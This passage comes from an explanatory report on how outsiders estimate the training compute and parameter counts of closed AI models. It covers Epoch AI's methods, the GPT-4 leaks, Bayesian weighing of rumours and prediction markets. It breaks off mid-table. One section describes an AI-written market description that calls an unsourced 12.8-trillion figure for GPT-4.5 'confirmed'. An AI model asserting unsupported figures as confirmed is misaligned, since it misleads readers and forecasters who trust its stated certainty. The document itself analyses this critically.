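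An outsider also cannot assume a standard ratio of tokens to parameters. Erdil explains that the scaling law that developers followed from 2020 recommended far more parameters per token than the one that replaced it in 2022. After that, developers had commercial reasons to train small models on even more data.

### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes neither set of inputs, Epoch can estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score and takes the median across benchmarks.

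Newer models get the same score with less compute, so Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It then tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew:

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
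| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 |

Across all tests, the method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do extra computation while answering and so may score higher than their training compute would suggest. Most leading models now reason this way, so the method is of little use for estimating their training compute.

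Epoch's estimates for closed models come from a mixture of methods:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and duration |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Anthropic's comments on cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models |
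| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements |

The GPT-4o row again shows that compute and size are only loosely connected. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o used nearly twice as much training compute as GPT-4, while Erdil estimated that it has about an eighth as many parameters. Both can be right if OpenAI trained GPT-4o on much more data.

Training compute can be estimated from a developer's remark about cost. Anthropic, for example, suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 an hour, $30 million would buy 15 million H100-hours, or about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. But "a few tens of millions" could mean $20 million or $60 million, and prices and utilisation also vary, so Epoch gives a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

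Epoch gives each entry in its database a confidence label. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31, each with 90% probability. A single label covers compute, parameter count and dataset size, and it reflects the least certain of the values entered, so a model's compute may be better known than its label suggests.

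### GPT-4

Epoch estimated GPT-4's training compute from secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites SemiAnalysis's figures, taken from leaked data, of around 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so 25,000 of them running at full speed for 95 days would perform 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ therefore implies a utilisation of about a third of peak speed.

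If the leak is accurate, estimates of GPT-4's training compute range only from 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for the shortest run at 30% utilisation, to 3.4 × 10²⁵, for the longest at 50%. Yet Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label allows anything from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Such a wide range makes sense as an allowance for the leak being wrong, but most people who accept the leak believe the range is much narrower.

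A smaller developer, Inflection, provides a weak cross-check. It reported 10²⁵ FLOP for its model Inflection-2 and said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch assumes that the newer model used at least as much compute as the older one, because it performed better. If so, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to Epoch's estimate. But Inflection may have based the 40% figure on the same rumours about GPT-4 as everyone else.

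### GPT-4.5 and the claim about GPT-5

Epoch AI has conflicting evidence about the training compute of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Its estimate from benchmark scores was 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and a training run of 90 to 165 days. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Epoch AI based the cluster size on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate.

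Epoch used these inputs only to estimate cost, but they can also be used to estimate compute. The midpoints of the two ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 63,000 chips and 122 days, which give 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation. Even the low ends of both ranges, at 30% utilisation, give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the benchmark estimate.

Remarks by OpenAI's staff fit the higher figure better. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the run, so OpenAI had to train across several. He described the aim as "another 10x jump", and ten times GPT-4 would be about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (That was the aim, which needn't be what OpenAI achieved.)

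The benchmark method probably underestimated GPT-4.5's training compute because it measures how much compute a typical model would need to reach the same scores. Its estimate is too low for a model that gets less than usual from its compute, and Transformer notes that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Li's test similarly underestimates the size of models that refuse many questions.

Later in 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argued that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. The argument is based on OpenAI's incentives and the time OpenAI had, and the article doesn't give a FLOP figure for GPT-5.

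Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training (learning to predict text) as for post-training (later training that shapes how the model answers). New post-training methods for reasoning then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's example, GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, and the new methods could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. These amounts are only illustrative. Elsewhere in the article, Epoch says GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million.

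This shows that OpenAI could have used less compute, but not that it did. It could instead have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or trained a smaller model for longer. Epoch argues that either would have needed experiments and training data that OpenAI didn't have, at a time when Anthropic was beating it at coding and customers had been waiting for a GPT-5 since 2023.

Chip supply also limits how large GPT-5's training run could have been. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000. By the hardware formula, 200,000 H100s at 35% utilisation would take about five and a half months to complete such a run. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments, so a 10²⁷ run is very unlikely, but it had ample chips for a run larger than GPT-4.5's.

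The claim therefore depends mostly on how far OpenAI scaled up post-training. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of compute tenfold every four months. Starting from the illustrative $2 million, two tenfold increases would bring spending to $200 million in eight months and close the gap with GPT-4.5. OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model, o1-preview, 11 months before GPT-5. Epoch's reasons for thinking that OpenAI couldn't scale so fast are plausible, but they are based on the company's constraints rather than on any measurement of GPT-5.

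### Power and cost: Grok 4

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the largest training run for which Epoch gives a figure, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI started from what was known about Grok 3's training and assumed how much xAI had scaled it up, relying largely on the company's public statements, which it calls "often vague". This gave 246 million H100-hours.

Epoch then converted the chip-hours into electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch multiplied this by 2.03 for the other equipment in the servers and network, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips in training draw about three-quarters of their peak power on average:

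$$246 \text{ million hours} \times 0.7 \text{ kW} \times 2.03 \times 1.2 \times 0.75 \approx 310 \text{ GWh}$$

At roughly $2 per H100-hour, the same chip-hours cost about $490 million. Epoch also calculated the cost from the price of the hardware, spread over its useful life, plus electricity, and again got $490 million. The agreement supports the rental price but not the number of chip-hours, because both calculations use the same number.

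The hours and the FLOP figure don't fit together very well. Doing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million H100-hours requires about 57% utilisation at the chips' 16-bit peak speed, above the range that Epoch considers typical. At 30–50%, the same hours would give 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster, for part of the training could explain the difference, or one of the two estimates may be wrong.

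An outsider can also work in reverse, estimating the number of chips from a site's electricity supply, which is hard to hide. Epoch tracks data centres through satellite images and permits. For a 100-megawatt site full of H100s, the multipliers in Epoch's Grok 4 analysis imply about 59,000 chips, while those in its database documentation (1.82 for server equipment and 1.08 for cooling and power losses) imply about 73,000. These estimates are close, but both depend on knowing which chips the site contains.

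A site's capacity is only an upper limit on the size of a training run there, and the limit has become very loose. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 GPT-4-sized training runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. Microsoft could use that capacity for one very large run, many smaller ones, or no training at all.

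The limit on a training run's length is less strict. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. In the worked case above, that would allow at most three times the compute of a 90-day run.

### What "training compute" includes

A company's total spending is a poor guide to the compute behind its latest model, because most of the money is spent on other things. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared total research and development (R&D) spending on compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind released models. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, while OpenAI's figure came from press reports.

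| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, abandoned ideas and models that the companies never released. Epoch says that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but this counts only the final run. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used more if experiments are included, since OpenAI's R&D spending on compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

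MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo models, and falls to 12.2% without them. Denain and Wu had to estimate the training cost of one of these, the video model Hailuo 02, at between $5 million and $51 million.

Even the final run is hard to measure when it includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. The model generates its attempts token by token, which leaves much of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning (1–10% in their appendix). If a developer splits its chip time equally between the two, with utilisations of 30% and 10%, reinforcement learning accounts for half of the cost but only a quarter of the FLOP.

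The rule of six operations per parameter also fails here. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If the model makes four attempts of equal length and the developer trains on one of them, each token used for training requires 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per active parameter.

Developers often describe their reinforcement learning compute only in relative terms, which makes their statements hard to use. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If Grok 3's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pre-training, the Grok 4 amount is still a minor addition, but if it used 10%, the Grok 4 amount equals all of Grok 3's pre-training compute.

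When a developer uses a large model to write synthetic training text for a smaller one, Epoch asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one. For estimating the smaller model's size, it should be left out, because the formula *C* = 6*ND* covers only operations on that model's own parameters. There is good reason to include it when estimating the cost of reproducing the model from scratch. The choice also matters for legal compute thresholds, because whether a model meets one can depend on which compute the developer has to count.

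### Closed models released in 2026

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has no closed model from 2026. That is weak evidence about how much compute those models used, because the list also lacks Grok 4 and GPT-5. In September 2026, Epoch still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It had done the same a year earlier, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened a forecasting question on the first run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but neither its list nor its statement about the largest known run gives a figure for GPT-6. Forum users have offered informal guesses, including one of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

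According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at that rate gives a rough estimate of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run by mid-2026. In 2025, however, Josh You told Transformer that he didn't expect a run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. The trend also describes the largest runs rather than the best models. Epoch found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

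Some newer research estimates the compute of whole companies rather than individual models. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the total compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) each use for research, training and serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

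If half of that went to R&D, and final runs took between 9.6% of R&D spending (OpenAI's share) and 22.6% (MiniMax's), Anthropic would have spent roughly $0.5 to $1.1 billion on final runs that quarter. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, this would buy 3 to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The half is a guess, and the result would cover every model Anthropic was training at the time. Dividing it among Fable, Opus and the rest would require another guess for each model.

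## Leaks, rumours and executives' remarks

Some figures for closed models come from people who claim to know the number. One is the 1.8 trillion parameters that Erdil assumed for GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameter count.

### The 100-trillion rumour

The first figure for GPT-4 to spread widely was 100 trillion parameters, about 55 times as high as 1.8 trillion. It came from Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras. In August 2021, Cerebras announced that a cluster of 192 of its machines could handle models of up to 120 trillion parameters (VentureBeat, 2021). The largest models then had about a trillion. In Wired's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, Feldman admitted that nobody had yet built a model of the size he was selling the cluster for. But he said, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," and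 added that it was several years away.

Feldman may have been honestly repeating what he had heard. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an investor in Cerebras, and the two companies talked. But Feldman had a commercial interest in the claim, because his product needed a customer planning a model a hundred times larger than any other. He was also describing a plan, which OpenAI had years to change. Altman later contradicted the figure when asked about it at a question-and-answer session.

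The claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters kept circulating after it was corrected. In January 2023, posts on Twitter compared that figure with GPT-3's 175 billion. Altman called the number "complete bullshit" in an interview that month, according to Futurism, and Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying, "I don't know where it all comes from." The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the picture that accompanied the rumours.

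Altman's denial deserves a lot of weight because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and he could find out its size. But he ruled out only one number, so his denial is equally consistent with a GPT-4 of 200 billion parameters and one of 10 trillion.

### Where 1.8 trillion came from

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. On 24 March, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) said the model had 1 trillion parameters, without citing a source. The reporter had spoken to eight people about Musk's break with OpenAI, and OpenAI declined to comment. The Decoder then attributed the figure to eight anonymous sources, though Semafor had not said whether any of them supplied it.

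George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, gave a different account on 20 June 2023 in *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. When a host suggested a trillion parameters, Hotz replied that GPT-4 had "220 billion in each head" and was an eight-way mixture. He named no source, and he had just said that he knew only "some rough numbers on the weights". In the episode notes, the hosts ask listeners not to obsess over the GPT-4 discussion because it is "mostly rumor".

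The figure of 1.76 trillion parameters is 8 × 220 billion. This multiplication is correct if the eight parts share no parameters, which fits Hotz's claim that OpenAI had trained the same model eight times. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the experts share part of the network, so the product is too high, as it is for Mixtral 8x7B.

Two people lent Hotz some support. Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI work on Microsoft's Bing, had hinted at a mixture of models the day before, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Bing used GPT-4, so Parakhin was in a good position to know. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the software library PyTorch at Meta, as writing that he "might have heard the same". Chintala's remark suggests that the number was circulating among researchers before Hotz made it public, but the two may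 have heard it from the same person.

On 10 July 2023, SemiAnalysis published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), which cites "many sources" without naming any. The free part of the article gives GPT-4's size only as more than 1 trillion parameters, but the paid part soon leaked, and The Decoder summarised it. According to the leaked part, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and uses two experts for each token.

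This account may not be independent of Hotz's, although it describes a different design. The totals are about the same, since 16 × 111 billion is 1.78 trillion. Two experts of 111 billion also make 222 billion, which is almost exactly Hotz's 220 billion, so his eight parts could be a garbled version of the same description, with the sixteen experts counted in pairs. If so, the totals agree because both accounts come from one description of GPT-4, and their agreement is little evidence that the description was accurate.

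Patel doesn't seem to have depended on Hotz, however. In *The AI Brick Wall*, published on 24 January 2023, before GPT-4 came out, Patel (2023) promised subscribers an account of the techniques GPT-4 would use. He later said in Latent Space's *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors* that he had discussed the mixture of experts in January and that "people didn't really notice it". If so, he knew the design five months before Hotz described it. That is good evidence that he had inside information, though he could have known the design without knowing the parameter count.

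At NVIDIA's conference in March 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide with a model called GPT-MoE-1.8T ("MoE" stands for mixture of experts). Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) notes that many viewers took this to be GPT-4. Jim Fan, a research manager at NVIDIA and former OpenAI intern, wrote "GPT-4-1.8T" in a post about the new chips. According to AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024), Huang himself put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, but the article paraphrases him and does not quote him.

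NVIDIA made the chips that trained GPT-4, so it could have learned the model's size from OpenAI. It could also have taken the number from SemiAnalysis, whose report had been circulating for eight months. NVIDIA has used GPT-MoE-1.8T on a product page to advertise how fast its chips run a very large model, and for that it needs only a believable example. According to Windows Report, OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the leaked figure.

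### Numbers change as people copy them

Several people who repeated these figures got them wrong. In a blog post on Hotz's claim, Rickard multiplied 8 by 220 billion and got 1.2 trillion instead of 1.76 trillion. LongPort's *GPT-4 "The Ultimate Revelation"* (2023) retold the SemiAnalysis report under a headline of 18 trillion parameters, although its own summary puts GPT-4 at "more than 10 times" the size of GPT-3, which fits 1.8 trillion. The key points at the top of The Decoder's article give the rumour Altman dismissed as 10 trillion parameters instead of 100 trillion.

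Thompson's (2023) reference page on GPT-4 lists 1.76 trillion parameters, but the footnote to that number quotes Semafor's figure of 1 trillion. The page also describes GPT-4 as about 5.7 times the size of GPT-3, which matches 1 trillion parameters rather than 1.76 trillion. Presumably Thompson updated the parameter count without changing the footnote or the comparison. A reader who saw the footnote without checking it would think that Semafor had reported 1.76 trillion.

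A tenfold error can go uncorrected for years when there is no official number to check it against. It is therefore worth tracing any leaked figure to its earliest version, even when the latest version comes from a respectable outlet.

### Access, incentive and independence

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how much a report should change a forecast. Let *H* be a claim about a model's size and *R* someone's report of it:

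$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(\text{not } H \mid R)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the report. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

A source with access to the true number has a high ratio, because that person is likely to give the number when it is right and unlikely to give it when it is wrong. An incentive usually lowers the ratio, since someone who gains from a claim may make it either way. Feldman had some access and a strong incentive, so his ratio was never high. (An incentive can also raise the ratio, as when an executive admits to a number that embarrasses the company.)

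For a second report, the probabilities have to take the first one into account:

$$\frac{P(R_2 \mid H, R_1)}{P(R_2 \mid \text{not } H, R_1)}$$

If the second writer would copy the first whatever the truth, the top and bottom are equal and the second report adds nothing.

Suppose a forecaster thinks it 20% likely that a closed model has more than 2 trillion parameters, which is odds of 1 to 4. An engineer at another company posts that it does. The forecaster thinks the engineer would be 30% likely to post this if it were true and 10% likely if it were false, a ratio of 3 to 1. Multiplying the original odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%.

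Now suppose the forecaster missed the post and instead reads five articles that repeat it. The probability should still be 43%, because all five websites would have run the story whether or not the claim was true. Treating the articles as five independent reports, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, bringing them to about 61 to 1, or 98%.

A reporter's checking does add evidence. If one of the five called a contact at the developer first, and had an 80% chance of publishing if the claim were true and a 40% chance if it were false, that article doubles the odds to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

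The reports of June 2023 were close to the simple case. A Weights & Biases article of 21 June, Rickard's post and The Decoder's original story of 28 June all relied on Hotz, so none of them is further evidence that he was right. Chintala's remark adds a little evidence. Patel and Wong add more because they knew early and gave more detail, but less than they would have if Hotz had said nothing. NVIDIA's slide is weaker evidence than theirs, since it would look the same if NVIDIA had only read the leak.

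Suppose a forecaster gave GPT-4 a 10% chance of having between 1.6 and 2 trillion parameters before hearing these reports. Likelihood ratios of 4 for Hotz, 4 for Patel and Wong, and 2 for NVIDIA would raise that to 78%. These ratios are guesses, but reaching 90% would take a combined ratio of 81 instead of 32, which seems too generous for three reports that may share an origin. So 1.8 trillion is a reasonable working figure for GPT-4, but it is not certain enough to call known.

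### A Microsoft paper and Google's model for Apple

In December 2024, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington published MEDEC, a test of whether language models can find errors in clinical notes. Their paper listed a parameter count for each model they tested, including about 1.76 trillion for GPT-4, 200 billion for GPT-4o, 300 billion for o1-preview, 8 billion for GPT-4o mini and 175 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many readers thought these numbers had been leaked, because Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models.

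The researchers cautioned that developers had not disclosed the exact counts and that most of the numbers were estimates. The list supports this. The 1.76 trillion given for GPT-4 is the product of Hotz's two numbers, and a Microsoft team studying clinical notes had no obvious way of learning the size of an Anthropic model. The figure for GPT-4o matches the one Erdil had published earlier that month, so it can confirm his estimate only if the team got it from another source.

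The sources for the report about Apple are more likely to have known the model's size. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a custom model with 1.2 trillion parameters, on which it would base a new Siri. Apple meant to run the model on its own servers, which need enough memory to hold every parameter, so some of its staff had to know the total. The two companies announced their partnership in January 2026 without giving a parameter count. Even if 1.2 trillion is right, it applies to a model built for Apple, and Google's own Gemini models may be larger or smaller.

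### Musk on Grok and on Claude

In April 2026, Elon Musk put Grok 4.20 at 0.5 trillion parameters, Claude Sonnet at 1 trillion and Claude Opus at 5 trillion. His company xAI makes Grok, so he can look up the first number. The other two are for a competitor's models, whose sizes are secret. He might have heard them from a supplier or from engineers who changed employers, worked them out from prices, or guessed.

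Musk has the same incentive for all three numbers. A Grok with a tenth of Opus's parameters looks very efficient if it performs nearly as well, so he gains from a low figure for his own model and high figures for Anthropic's. His access largely makes up for this in the Grok figure, but nothing makes up for it in the Claude figures.

Suppose that, before hearing Musk's remarks, a forecaster gives a 10% chance that Grok 4.20 has close to 0.5 trillion parameters and a 10% chance that Opus has close to 5 trillion. If the forecaster uses a likelihood ratio of 20 for Musk's remark about his own product and 2 for his remark about a rival's, the Grok probability rises to 69% and the Opus probability to only 18%. Proof that Musk was right about Grok would barely change the Opus probability, because it would show only that he knows his own company's product.

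According to the Russian news report *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi*, Musk also announced in July that a new xAI model with 2 trillion parameters would finish the first stage of its training the following week and was better than Grok 4.5 in every respect. He should know the size of a model his company is training. But xAI could still distil it into a smaller one before release, so the model customers eventually use may have fewer parameters.

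The same report also gives a figure of about 1.5 trillion parameters for Grok 4.5. This figure comes from Min Choi, whom the report calls a researcher, though a hurried reader could easily attribute it to Musk. Choi had compared Grok 4.5 with Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and that comparison started the discussion in which Musk made his announcement. If Musk saw the 1.5 trillion figure and didn't correct it, that is weak evidence that it isn't far too high, because he would have wanted to correct a number that made Grok look less efficient than it is.

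### Ten trillion for Mythos and GPT-6

Rumours in 2026 put both Claude Mythos and GPT-6 at about 10 trillion parameters. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a Chinese article of 11 August, shows how weak the basis for such figures can be. It introduces the GPT-6 figure as a rumour and gives no source, but later describes it as if OpenAI had published it to claim the lead over its competitors.

The rest of the article seems unreliable. Its author estimates that Mythos 5 has about 8 trillion parameters and attributes the model to OpenAI, then calls it Claude Mythos 5 a few paragraphs later. The author gives 3.5 trillion for Qwen 3.8, whereas NVIDIA gives 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active parameters for Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's largest open-weight model. The author also puts OpenAI's Astra below 10 trillion. OpenAI later sold Astra as GPT-6, so people can cite the article both for and against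 a GPT-6 with 10 trillion parameters.

By the article's calculation, training a model with 10 trillion total and 1 trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over four times Epoch's figure for GPT-4. A leading developer could afford that. Alibaba trained a 10-trillion-parameter model, M6, in 2021 on 512 chips in ten days, though according to the article it was weaker than today's small open models.

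This makes a GPT-6 of 10 trillion parameters possible, and a forecaster should allow for that before hearing any rumour. The rumour itself adds very little evidence, because someone would probably have attached that figure to GPT-6 whatever its size. Ten trillion is the next round number above the trillion or so parameters that most people expect of a leading model. People had attached 100 trillion to GPT-4 in much the same way.

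### The "confirmed" size of GPT-4.5

In March 2025, a user of the prediction market Manifold opened the question *Which LLM has more parameters?* (2025), which asks whether GPT-4.5 or Grok 3 is larger. The user included an AI-written description with the claim that GPT-4.5 "has been confirmed to have approximately 12.8 trillion parameters", but doubted that the description was trustworthy and guessed that each model had about 4 trillion, give or take a factor of 2.

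The description includes no person, document or date to support the 12.8 trillion figure, although the word "confirmed" and the decimal place make it look much more reliable than a rumour. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of its leading models for two years, so other people would have reported a real announcement. A language model can produce "confirmed" and "12.8" without any announcement, because both are typical of the product descriptions in its training data.

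The likelihood ratio may not be exactly 1, because the AI system could have picked up the number from a web page whose writer had heard it from someone at OpenAI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that GPT-4.5 has between 12 and 14 trillion parameters, and thinks the system would print a number in that range with probability 3% if this were true and 2% if it were not. Seeing such a number would raise the forecaster's estimate from 4% to 5.9%. A forecaster who took "confirmed" at face value would raise it to nearly 100%.

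The market page is public, so another AI system may repeat the 12.8 trillion figure without the user's warning. Someone who later finds it on three websites will face the same problem as with the five articles, but won't be able to trace it back to a person like Hotz whose access they could judge. When one trader on the page asked for legitimate sources, another bet that there wouldn't be any for a few years.

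## What prediction markets say about hidden model sizes

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated claim is true, so anyone who doubts a rumour about a model's size can bet against it. The price serves as a probability. Manifold, which hosts the question about GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, has several markets on model sizes. People who know the answer have a reason to trade, so the price could in principle reveal a size the developer keeps secret.

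### How a secret gets into a price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a closed model has more than a trillion total parameters, and nothing otherwise. At a price of 60 cents, a trader who thinks this is 80% likely expects to gain 20 cents per contract. An engineer who knows it is true is certain to gain 40 cents per contract, and should keep buying until the price approaches $1 or her money runs out.

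An engineer who knows a model's parameter count can move the market price, but how far depends partly on how much money she has. If every trader bets to maximise the long-run growth of their money, the price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Nine traders with $100 each who think a claim about the count is 50% likely to be true would set a price of 50 cents. If an engineer who knows the claim is true joins them with $100, the price rises to 55 cents, and if she has $900, it rises to 75 cents.

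Other traders can learn from her orders without knowing who placed them. Suppose a tenth of orders come from people who know the answer, and the rest are equally likely to be purchases or sales. Then 55% of orders are purchases if the claim is true and 45% if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each purchase multiplies the odds by 55/45, or about 1.22. Ten more purchases than sales would raise the probability from 50% to 88%. A few informed traders can therefore move the price even when the other traders have much more money. But if the buyers are copying one another, their purchases are not independent evidence, just as ten articles that repeat the same leak are not.

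### The hydrogen bomb's fuel

In the early 1950s, Armen Alchian, an economist at the military research organisation RAND, wanted to know which metal fuelled the new American hydrogen bomb. RAND's engineers wouldn't tell him. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) describes how Alchian looked up the producers of lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium in a government yearbook and followed their share prices. Lithium Corporation of America's stood out, so he circulated a memo naming lithium. Two days later, RAND told him to withdraw it. He was right. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested Castle Bravo, its first hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel.

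The memo is lost, so Newhard reconstructed the study from share prices in the *Wall Street Journal*:

| Company | Metal | Return in March 1954 | Return in 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation of America | Lithium | 28% | 461% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | 20% | 62% |
| American Smelting and Refining | Thallium | 15% | 61% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | −5% | 64% |
| Dow Jones index | – | 2% | 43% |

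Lithium Corporation's shares had already risen from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on the last trading day before the test. They reached $13.125 three weeks after the test and ended the year at $28.75.

These prices clearly pointed to lithium, but it is less clear that they revealed a secret. *Popular Science* had speculated about lithium in hydrogen bombs in 1952. On 28 January 1954, the *Wall Street Journal* called it "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb" and named three producers, including Lithium Corporation. The company's ordinary business was also growing, which gave investors another reason to buy. In November 1953, it reported nine-month profits of $113,071, up from $16,446 a year earlier.

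Alchian's own account doesn't match the records either. He remembered the share price rising from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December, and writing the memo in January. Newhard's data show a low of $3.50 in September and a price of $5.125 at the end of December. Either Alchian wrote the memo later than he remembered or he relied on a much smaller rise.

In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) tested whether Alchian could have reached his conclusion from the 1953 prices alone. The test takes the average weekly return from January to July 1953 as normal and adds up the returns above it from August onwards. Lithium Corporation's excess return became statistically significant in mid-November, before the profit report, and stayed significant until mid-December apart from one dip. But this result depends heavily on which months count as normal. If the normal period ends in June instead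 of July, the excess return is significant only at the 10% level. If the normal period also includes the months after the bomb tests, there is little significant excess until the end of March 1954.

### The Challenger disaster

The other well-known case has a much clearer starting time. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and the news reached the Dow Jones wire eight minutes later. At 11:52, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, because too many people wanted to sell. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, compared the four main contractors:

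| Company | Role | Share of sales to NASA | Fall on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.2% | 11.9% |
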